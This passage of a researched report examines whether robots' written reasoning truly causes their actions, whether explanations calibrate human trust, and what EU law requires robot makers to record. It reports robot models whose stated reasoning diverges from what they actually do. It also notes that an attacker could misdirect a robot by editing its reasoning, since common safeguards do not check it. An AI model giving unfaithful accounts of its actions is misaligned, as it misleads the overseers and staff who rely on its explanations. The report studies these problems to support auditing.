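Their scores are averages over 1,000 steps, which could hide the steps that matter most. The text may make a difference only when there is a choice to make, as there was in the corridor, whereas a robot arm halfway to a cup just has to keep going. A high score would not settle the question either, because half-finished reasoning is an unusual input that might disturb the movement regardless of which words are missing. Keeping the text complete and changing its meaning is a more informative test.

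### Swapping the objects in the text

Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short piece of reasoning before every ten movements. They used ten simulated tasks, such as turning on a stove, all set in the same scene. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "stove" might become "cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts, and success always means completing the original task.

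| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct reasoning, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the words help drive the robot's actions. The instructions and starting positions were the same, but inserting the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved. The scene was compatible with every task, so only the inserted text could have indicated which one to do.

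The words were only one cause of the robot's actions, however. With a correct instruction, the robot did the right task 76.5% of the time even though its reasoning named the wrong objects. Someone reading only the reasoning would have been misled about what the robot would do. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that inserting the correct reasoning would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it fell 38 points short. They published the failed prediction, which makes their other results easier to trust.

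The text also mattered much less when the scene made the task obvious. In three other sets of tasks, swapping the objects in the reasoning reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. A corridor with a trolley across it may be a similar case, because the picture alone strongly suggests the robot should stop or go round.

Another model, GraspVLA, behaved very differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers gave it an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. It did the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the one in the instruction.

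If people can correct a robot through its reasoning, an attacker with access to its software can misdirect it the same way. Trinh and colleagues point out that common safeguards, such as filtering instructions and asking for confirmation, do not check the reasoning.

### A definition of faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves a robot's performance. In their example, a self-driving car finds a fallen tree in its lane, writes that the next lane is clear and that the line between the lanes is dashed, and then changes lanes. The reasoning is functional if the car drives better with it. It is faithful only if those reasons determine the manoeuvre. If they do, the car should carry straight on when somebody removes the tree from the image.

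Their formal definition divides the text into a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification (*z*₂) and a command (*z*₃). With *o* for the camera picture and *a* for the movement, a faithful model works as a chain:

*o* → *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃ → *a*

Each part depends only on the one before it, so the picture can affect the movement only through the words. To test this, someone changes one part of the text and lets the model continue from there. For a faithful model with *K* parts of text,

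p(*a* | do(*z*ₖ = *z*′ₖ), *o*, *z*₍<ₖ₎) = E[ p(*a* | *z*_K) ]

Here *z*₍<ₖ₎ is the text before the edit, and "do" means that someone has set part *k* to a new value, *z*′ₖ. The left side gives the probability of each movement after the edit, while the model can still see the picture. The right side gives the probability when the movement depends only on the final command, averaged over the commands the model might write after the edit. If the two are equal, the picture affects the movement only through the final command. For example, if someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right even though the picture had led it to stay in its lane.

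Taken literally, this is too strict for a robot that steers by camera. "Swerve left" does not specify how sharply to turn, so the robot also needs its camera image of the wall. In a workable version, the words would determine the manoeuvre, leaving details such as the sharpness of the turn to depend on the image. An auditor would have to decide before the test which differences count as details, because otherwise a manufacturer could excuse almost any failure.

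### Two hundred pairs of explanations

Foutter and colleagues also examined whether better driving goes with better reasoning. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of Nvidia driving models that write their reasoning. One was trained on examples, and the later one was also trained by reward (reinforcement learning). For each of 200 driving scenes, an annotator looked at the picture and both versions' explanations, then judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version planned a path closer to the one an expert driver took.

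The later version's steering improved most reliably when the annotator preferred its reasoning. But its path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so training had made the car drive better in ways its explanations did not reflect.

Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the connection inconclusive. The annotator sorted the 200 scenes into six categories, an average of only 33 in each. The researchers also observed the text without editing it, so the study cannot show whether the words caused any particular movement.

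### Five checks multiplied together

Editing the text over and over is impractical as a training method, according to Foutter and colleagues. They therefore use five checks that need only the picture, the text and the planned path:

- The scene description fits the picture.
- The justification follows from the scene description.
- The command follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the command.
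- The path also fits the justification.

The last check catches mismatches between the robot's justification and its path that the other checks can miss. Suppose the delivery robot writes that it will slow down and pass the trolley carefully, and its command is "swerve left". If it swerves at full speed, the path fits the command but not the justification.

Each check scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and the overall score is the product of the five:

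F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

A single failed check makes the total zero, which is a demanding standard even for a good robot. If each of the five checks passes 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five pass about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), so about 23% of the explanations fail at least one check.

The best planner in the study passed the five individual checks 69.2%, 86.4%, 97.3%, 82.5% and 71.1% of the time. If failures were independent, it would have passed all five in 34% of cases, but it did so in 61.4% because its bad explanations tended to fail several checks at once. An assessor should therefore count the explanations that pass every check instead of multiplying the separate rates.

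Foutter and colleagues prove that passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness. If the words carry everything from the picture to the movement, each part follows from the one before, and a perfect judge would find no mismatch. The proof assumes that the network uses words in their ordinary sense. A badly trained network might speed up *because* it had written "slow down", and its words would then fail the check even though they caused the movement. A failed check still shows that the explanation would mislead a reader, whether or not the words caused the movement.

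Passing the checks does not show that the stated reasoning drives the action. Suppose the delivery robot meets a trolley when the left side is clear. It writes that the left side is clear, that swerving will avoid the trolley and that it should swerve left, and then it does so. All five checks pass. But the network may turn left whenever it detects a trolley and write text that fits, and nothing in the picture, the text or the path would reveal this.

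### Training with Pinocchio

People cannot check every explanation that a model produces during training, so Foutter and colleagues trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to do it. They collected 40,000 examples of driving explanations, some deliberately corrupted, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label each check as consistent or inconsistent. Four people labelled 100 of the explanations, and Gemini agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio learned from Gemini's labels. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent examples, was 87%.

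The researchers then used Pinocchio's estimates to reward the driving model. For each check, the reward was the logarithm of the estimated probability that the check passed. A probability of 0.95 lowers the total reward by about 0.05, while a probability of 0.1 lowers it by 2.3, so the model gains most by fixing its worst inconsistencies. The model also received rewards for an accurate path and the right format.

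The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany for versions of the model trained on American roads. All the reward-trained versions started from the version in the first row.

| Training | Passed all five checks | Average path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
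| Rewards including Pinocchio's | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The model trained with Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent explanations, though its path error was about 4% larger than the lowest. Compared with the version trained to reason like an expert, it improved most in how well its words matched its path. Its scene descriptions remained a weakness. According to Gemini, 31% of them did not fit the picture, compared with 23% for the expert-reasoning version.

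The evidence is also weaker because Gemini both labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio and judged the final results. If Gemini tends to approve a certain style of explanation, the planner could learn that style and score better without becoming more consistent. A judge that wasn't involved in the training would give stronger evidence.

### Hazards that were never on the road

In the most interesting experiment, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add a danger to each of 66 German driving pictures, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. A model that responds to its surroundings should then change both its reasoning and its path.

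The Pinocchio-trained planner responded appropriately in its reasoning in 18.2% of scenes and in its path in 31.8%. It did both, with reasoning that correctly accounted for the path, in only 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. In one example, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing down, while the Pinocchio-trained planner wrote that it would brake and did.

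Foutter and colleagues describe the difference as a 1.6-fold improvement. If each model gave one answer per scene, the difference is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. Gemini also judged these results. The pictures looked unlike anything the models had seen in training, and the models planned a path but did not drive it. The researchers treat the scores as a rough indication.

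The other percentages correspond to about 21 scenes in which the path responded appropriately and 12 in which the reasoning did. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded to the danger although the reasoning did not. Some of these may be luck, since a car that was slowing down anyway would appear to respond. But we would expect this pattern if the picture could affect the path without going through the reasoning.

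### Changing "swerve left" to "stop"

An auditor could apply the intervention test to the delivery robot in a simulator or in a real, empty corridor. The auditor would load the camera image and instruction from just before the swerve, edit the robot's text and let the network continue. The table shows what should happen if the words drive the movement.

| Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Remove the text and put it back unchanged | The robot swerves left |
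| Change "swerve left" to "go round on the left" | The robot swerves left |
| Change "swerve left" to "stop" | The robot stops |
| Change "the left side is clear" to "someone is on the left", and let the model write the rest | The robot writes a different command and does not swerve left |

The first two edits are controls, because inserting text can disturb a network even when the words are the same. When Trinh and colleagues reinserted a model's own reasoning, one number in its next movement changed by up to 0.024, and the largest shift in position in that movement was 0.092. If the delivery robot also behaved oddly in the control tests, its stopping after the third edit would be weak evidence that its stated reasoning drives its actions.

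If the robot still swerves after its written command is changed to "stop", the command did not cause the swerve. If it stops, the command affects its actions, but the stated reason may not. The network might write "swerve left" whenever it detects a trolley, then follow that command. The last edit tests for this by changing the reason and letting the model write the command that follows. If the reason is changed to say that someone is on the left and the model still writes "swerve left", the command did not depend on the corridor being clear.

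These models often include some randomness, so the auditor would have to repeat each edit many times and would probably get a mixed result like that of Trinh and colleagues. If the robot stopped in 70 of 100 replays, the hospital could say that the words usually determine what the robot does, but could not be sure that they did on the afternoon of the accident.

Editing the text also cannot reveal a cause that the text never mentions, so the auditor would still need to vary the situation itself.

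### Can training make the reasoning faithful?

A network rewarded for consistency between its text and its movements can improve by basing the movements on the text, or by generating them from the picture and getting better at writing text to match. Pinocchio may not distinguish these cases, because it receives only the picture, the text and the path, which could be the same in both.

There is some reason to hope for the first outcome. The model writes its text before it moves, so the text is already in the network's input when it produces a matching path. Copying the decision from the text may be easier than working it out again from the picture. But the network could just as well determine the movement before it writes anything. To test this, researchers could edit the same model's text before and after this training. If the training works as intended, the edits should change the movements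 more often afterwards.

Rewarding a model for completing its task may also help make its written reasoning drive its actions. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) found that a model that had only learned to imitate written reasoning gained nothing from it when conditions changed. Its success fell by 32.0 points, compared with 31.6 for a model that did not reason. The developers therefore added rewards for success that covered the reasoning and the movements together. Trinh and colleagues later tested the finished model and found that its actions do depend on its written reasoning, but they did not test a version without those rewards, so the rewards may not be the cause.

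A more dependable solution is to restrict the information available to the part that moves the robot. A language model could choose one command from a short list, such as "stop" or "swerve left", and pass only that command to a conventional controller with its own distance sensors. The command would then determine the manoeuvre by design, and the recorder could store it as a true cause. The robot would lose some of the flexibility that makes vision-language-action models attractive, and the reasons it stated for choosing the command would still need testing.

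### Robots that reason without words

Some developers are dropping written reasoning. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) moves the reasoning into the network's internal numbers, so the robot writes nothing while it works and responds faster. Wu, Matsushima and Ota argue that language is also too coarse for controlling movement, because one written step may cover many separate movements and cannot easily express exact positions and forces.

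Their own model generates its movements from a series of "continuous thoughts", which are lists of numbers. It completed 40.4% more of the parts of its tasks than π0.5 on one real robot and 26.3% more on another. During training, a second copy of the network had to predict the right movements from the same numbers. The researchers call the thoughts "verifiable" for this reason, but the test only shows that another network can use them. A person could not tell from the numbers why the robot made a particular movement.

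*MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates how far away things are, then plans a path of up to five points that people can see as a line on the camera picture. A nurse who saw the line bend to the left would know where a delivery robot was about to go, though not why. Users can also draw a line for the robot to follow. But the model receives that line as part of the camera picture, so the fact that the robot follows it does not show that it also follows the lines it plans itself.

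If a robot does not put its reasoning into words, an auditor cannot read that reasoning or replace "swerve left" with "stop". The auditor could still swap the robot's internal numbers between two scenes, as researchers have done with other parts of robot networks, but would first have to work out what the numbers represent. A manufacturer might add a separate program that answers "why" questions, but a hospital could easily mistake its after-the-fact explanations for the robot's own reasoning.

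Losing the written reasoning matters less if it was never faithful, since a robot that writes nothing cannot reassure anyone with a false account. But if wordless models keep performing better, manufacturers will have a commercial reason to use them, and a rule that relies on readable reasoning will cover fewer robots. Replaying the scene with a dummy on the left would still work as a test, because it depends only on what the robot does.

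## Do explanations help people judge a robot, or only make them trust it?

Explanations can help people judge a robot or only make them trust it, depending on what the explanations contain and whether people can check them. A live display of one robot's decisions nearly doubled observers' scores on how well they understood it. But in a simulated emergency, far more people followed a robot that had already made mistakes if it gave them a reason, even a misleading one.

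Winfield and Jirotka expect transparency to build public trust, as do Farooq and Iqbal. But if a hospital's delivery robot swerves without checking, the hospital would be safer if its staff trusted the robot less.

### More trust and calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the robot is. A nurse's trust is calibrated if she lets a delivery robot through a crowded ward while it has a good record, and stops once she sees it fail to detect people. If its friendly explanations persuade her to keep letting it through, she overtrusts it. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) also warns of the opposite, undertrust, in which people trust a robot less than it deserves.

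According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust in a system is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers therefore typically vary how trustworthy a system is and measure whether people's reliance on it changes.

Many robot experiments measure only how much people trust the robot, and explanations do not always increase that trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust fell after a robot refused to help. By the end, it had recovered to an average of 7.89 among the 19 people who heard an explanation and 6.21 among the 19 who did not. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people trusted a conventional planning program more than a language model because its plans were more often correct. Adding explanations to the language model's plans made no significant difference to trust.

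Trust ratings also don't always reflect important differences between robots. In *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) had 98 people solve a task with a robot that either corrected their false beliefs or went along with their incorrect instructions. The two groups trusted their robots about equally.

### Watching a robot make decisions

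Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, directly tested how well people understood R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. R5 has six "drives", such as avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and sleeping to save its battery, and a program decides which takes priority. A screen showed the drives and highlighted the active ones as the robot moved.

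In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In the other, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol, some with the display and some without. Everyone then described what the robot was doing and why, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 6 against the robot's program.

| Result | Video, no display | Video, with display | Live, no display | Live, with display |
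|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

This is good evidence that transparency can improve understanding, because the researchers knew the right answers and the display came directly from the program that chose the actions. Observers also needed no training. But many people who saw the display still misunderstood the robot, including some with technical degrees. For example, one wondered whether it would throw something into a bucket.

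The table also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's own reports of understanding. In the video experiment, the display greatly improved accuracy but hardly changed how many people said they understood the robot. In the live experiment, 89% of those who saw the display said they understood the robot's objective, although their average score was only 3.52 out of 6.

Wortham and colleagues did not test whether better understanding led people to rely on the robot more appropriately. Their method also works best for explicitly programmed robots, because a neural network may have no drives to highlight.

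### What a TOROS score means

The TOROS questionnaire measures how transparent a robot seems. The researchers behind *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* developed it in three stages:

1. They wrote 64 statements about a robot's behaviour, for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).
2. They showed 322 people pictures of a robot going to its charging station. Different versions made the robot more or less explainable, legible and predictable. The researchers then looked for statements that people tended to answer alike, and removed weak or repetitive ones.
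3. They tested the remaining 26 statements on 901 people in English, German and Italian, using videos of a Pepper robot that behaved more or less transparently.

The 26 statements form three groups: ten on illegibility, such as "I am unsure what the robot does", seven on explainability and nine on predictability. In the third stage, the more transparent robot scored about two points higher on the seven-point scale, so TOROS clearly detects differences that people notice. However, the groups overlap, since making the robot more predictable also made it seem more explainable.

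A high score cannot show that an explanation is true, because people rate statements such as "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions" without seeing the robot's program. The predictability statements have a similar weakness, since someone can feel confident about predicting the robot's next move and be wrong.

People also trusted the more transparent Pepper more, which the researchers treat as support for the scale. That is reasonable if the scale is meant to measure a perception that influences trust, but it does not show that the robot deserved the extra trust. The same applies to the finding in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more.

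### Following a robot that has already failed

People may overtrust a robot before it explains anything. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide 26 people to a room, one at a time. It guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a smoke alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. Outside the room, the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 people followed its directions instead of leaving through the marked exit they had entered by.

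The researchers also tested more serious robot failures, which brought the total number of volunteers to 42, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). In some trials, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. Only three of the 42 left through the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World. In another variation, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two went in and two stayed with the robot, the Daily Dot reports.

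Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites a study in which people followed a robot partly out of enthusiasm for being in an experiment. Obedience in a staged fire is therefore weaker evidence of trust than it looks, though the small effect of the robot's recent mistakes is still worrying.

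In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested whether people are more likely to follow a robot that gives a reason. They recruited 240 people online for a simulation in which a robot first led them in a figure of eight around some office cubicles. During the emergency that followed, the robot pointed one way while a crowd ran the other, and the exits were equally far away.

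| The robot's message | People who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last message was misleading because the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's, but people had no way to check. It persuaded significantly more of them than the request alone. The empty reason, "because I am a robot", persuaded slightly more, but that increase could be chance. A longer explanation did not persuade more people than the short one, and it added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

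Without a message, only 12% of people followed the robot in the simulation, whereas everyone followed it in Robinette's main experiment. These results do not contradict each other, because people in the simulation could follow a crowd instead and faced no real smoke. But they make it hard to predict what people would do in a real fire.

### Do people notice when an explanation is wrong?

People can notice a wrong explanation if they can compare it with what they see. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) gave 232 people simulated rides in a self-driving car whose explanations were accurate or contained errors. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, scores for willingness to rely on the car averaged 3.65 with accurate explanations, 2.43 with a low level of errors and 1.60 with a high level.

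The errors also lowered people's ratings of the car's driving, although the car drove the same way every time. The lower ratings could be reasonable if the driving program produced the explanations, because a wrong explanation might mean that the car had misread the road. But if a separate text generator produced them, the errors would be little evidence about the driving, and people would be trusting the car too little.

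An explanation is harder to judge when people cannot check it on the spot. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a household robot tells someone to take their medicine at 4 p.m., though the person remembers 5 p.m. One version of the robot only stated the time. A more transparent version cited its records, which mentioned an iPad and a shared family account.

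The records changed people's suspicions. The share who thought somebody else had altered the robot's information rose from 5% to 35%, while the share who blamed the user's memory or actions fell from 50% to 22%. But most people who chose one of the two times still chose the robot's, 63% with the transparent version and 73% with the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The video did not establish which time was correct, so following the robot was not necessarily wrong. Still, someone who suspects another person has changed a medicine schedule should probably check before taking the medicine.

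An unfaithful explanation is even harder to detect, because the real reason is inside the system. Most recent evidence on whether people notice comes from studies of language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Sharma and others, who found that people who saw only one kind of explanation rated answers as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful.

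In their own experiment, Palod and colleagues gave five groups of 25 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The table shows how often they accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers were calculated from the accuracy rates that the researchers report.

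| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| A summary of that text | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

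Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help. But in their figures, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full reasoning text widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. The advantage of the two-sided arguments was that people accepted fewer wrong answers, which matters most if a mistake could hurt someone. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, though, so the drop in acceptance from 53.3% to 46.9% could be chance.

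A bad explanation can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. People already have opinions about songs, which may make them harder to persuade than someone looking for a fire exit.

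### When people want an explanation

Robots could also explain themselves less often. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 people from universities about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. For example, when asked to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, it went to the dishwasher first. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

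Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next level. Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation:

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
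| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action itself | 1.53 |

People surveyed wanted the robot to say something like "The dishwasher is closed, so I am opening it first." Contrastive explanations serve a similar purpose by leaving out reasons the listener already accepts. The survey was small and used written scenarios with a single picture. It asked what seemed useful, not what helped people spot mistakes.

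The researchers used the results to design a method for BDI robots to decide when to explain an action and what to say. For each action, the robot keeps a list of what the user expects it to do next. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list. The explanation gives the conditions that led to the robot's current plan and the steps it will take to change those conditions. The researchers built a working prototype but did not test it with users.

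Explaining only surprising actions would prevent many tedious explanations, but an action can be familiar and still be dangerous. After the delivery robot explained one swerve around a trolley, it would treat later swerves as expected and say nothing. Nurses might get used to a robot that always turned left without learning that it never checked for people. The robot should therefore record the reason for every action, even if it explains only the surprising ones aloud.

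### Helping people find the mistakes

A robot can also show its uncertainty. The delivery robot, for example, might report that it is 80% sure the left side is clear. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which confidence scores helped calibrate people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Similarly, if the robot reported 80% confidence in each of ten corridors and was wrong about two, nurses would not know which two. The scores also have to be accurate, and Palod and colleagues cite other work which found that language models often overstate their confidence.

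People can also test an explanation by using it to predict what the system will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants see a language model's answer to one question and guess its answer to a related one, then read an explanation and guess again. The researchers tell them to predict the model's answer even if they think it will be wrong, so the test measures whether they understand the model, not whether they agree with it.

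A hospital could do the same during staff training. After the robot says that it passed a trolley on the left because that side was clear, the trainer asks the nurses what it would do if a dummy were standing on that side, then runs the test. If they expect it to stop and it swerves into the dummy, they learn that they trusted it too much.

The choice of test situations matters, because an explanation can support many correct predictions and still fail in an important case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations generally helped other models predict their behaviour, but about 7% of explanations from the leading models led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. The nurses would need to see the robot with a patient on the left, with someone using a walking frame and in a corridor with no way past, not just with another trolley.

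## What does the law require robot makers to record, explain and disclose?

From 20 January 2027, EU law will require makers of some robots to record data on safety decisions and to design each robot to tell its operator what it is about to do and why. New cars in the EU must already have crash recorders. But none of the main laws in the EU, Britain or the United States expressly requires anyone to check that the reason a robot gives for an action is what actually caused it.

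Most of the European rules are either new or about to start:

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act's right to an explanation, at least on paper |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
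| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for certain products, such as medical devices, and the deadline for similar rules on machinery |

### Most robots have left the AI Act's main regime

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. It can also qualify through what European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) calls the product safety route, which applies when the AI is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws and the product needs an outside body's approval before sale. Annex III does not list carrying medicines along a corridor, so a delivery robot could only qualify through the product route.

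That route changed in July 2026 with EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus. The Act divides the safety laws into two sections. Products in Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly, while only a few articles, on matters such as classification and real-world testing, apply to those in Section B. The omnibus moved machinery, which legally includes most robots, from Section A to Section B.

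Having WiFi doesn't bring the robot back into the high-risk category, even though radio equipment is still in Section A. Under the omnibus, needing outside approval doesn't make a product high-risk if the approval is required only because of risks, such as radio interference, that don't affect health or safety.

Medical devices also remain in Section A, so a surgical robot that uses AI for safety will normally have to meet these requirements from August 2028:

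- *Article 12*: the system automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works.
- *Article 19*: the maker keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.
- *Article 13*: the hospital gets instructions and can interpret the system's output. Where applicable, the instructions describe any features that help explain that output.
- *Article 14*: people can oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the temptation to rely on it too much, and overriding or stopping it.

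The text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions events but not the reasons for them. A surgical robot could log that it withdrew an instrument at 10.42 without recording why. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that event logs also miss failures in how people and AI divide the work. For example, the surgeon may have thought the robot was in control while the robot was waiting for the surgeon, and a list of movements might not show this.

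The European Commission's *Article 13* comes closer to requiring truth, since the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". But the instructions describe the system in general, and nobody has to check the explanation the system gives after a particular operation.

Some surgical robots will be sold for years without meeting these requirements, because a maker that sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

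### A right to an explanation that rarely covers robots

Article 86 sounds like the most useful part of the Act for an injured patient. Under the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation using the system. These must cover the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them and the main elements of that decision.

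The right applies only to systems on the Annex III list, so it does not cover the delivery robot or, normally, a surgical robot. It is also limited to decisions that the deployer makes based on the system's output, and the delivery robot's swerve was not the hospital's decision. The right could apply to a robot at the emergency entrance that ranks arriving patients by urgency, because emergency triage is on the list. A patient who waited too long could ask what part the ranking played.

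Even then, it is unclear when the right begins. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives the date as 2 August 2026. The omnibus did not change that date, but it postponed until December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk. A hospital could argue that, until then, there are no high-risk systems to explain. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, had already published doubts about the right's practical effect, partly because it overlaps with an existing right in data protection law.

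### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Makers may continue to supply robots that were already on the market under the old rules. The text on EUR-Lex contains four requirements that bear on transparency:

- The robot must keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload.
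- If it has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions. The data must last for one year.
- Where relevant, a robot of that kind must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why".
- Where relevant, an autonomous mobile robot must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its movements, and warn of danger. The supervisor must be able to stop it.

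The one-year requirement is much stricter than the draft standard for an ethical black box, which lets the recorder overwrite its oldest data when the memory is full. At the rates used earlier for the delivery robot, ten records and two pictures a second, a year of continuous operation would take up about 6.5 terabytes (738 megabytes × 8,760 hours). Without pictures, it would take up about 158 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The regulation does not specify the sampling rate, whether to include pictures or what counts as data on a decision, so a maker could record a short code for each safety decision and argue that this is enough.

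It is also unclear which robots have "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a robot that continues to learn on the ward. But many neural networks stop learning before sale, and a maker might argue that a network with fixed weights does not evolve. If regulators accepted this argument, the one-year requirement would not apply to many of the robots whose decisions are hardest to explain. It presumably would not apply to robots that follow fixed, readable rules either, but an investigator could read those rules.

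The words "and why" have limited force, though they are remarkable in a safety law. They appear in a bracketed example in a passage on ergonomics, which is mainly about making machines less tiring and stressful to work with. They cover only what the robot plans to do, so they don't require it to explain what it has done. They also apply only to operators, a group that includes the people who clean, move and repair the robot. The patient in the corridor could not expect the explanation that a cleaner could, because the patient is only an "exposed person".

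The regulation also doesn't explain how to test the stated reason, which leaves the same gap as IEEE 7001's requirement for a "why" function. Outside bodies must assess robots in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, so they could at least ask about the stated reason. Authorities can also request the source code or programming logic of safety software. *Why the Regulation Matters*, by the automation company Festo, notes that makers must keep this material for at least ten years. For an explicitly programmed robot, it could show whether the rule for turning left ever checks the left side.

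The regulation deals better with tampering. A robot must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and must be able to identify the safety software installed on it. An investigator could then find out whether somebody had updated the delivery robot's software between its approval and the accident.

By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements on logging, instructions, human oversight, quality management, log retention, monitoring robots after sale and reporting serious incidents. It does not have to carry over the Act's right to an explanation (Article 86) or the rule that deployers keep their own logs for at least six months, though a deployer such as a hospital will often be the first to know that the logs are needed.

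### Why a maker might want good records

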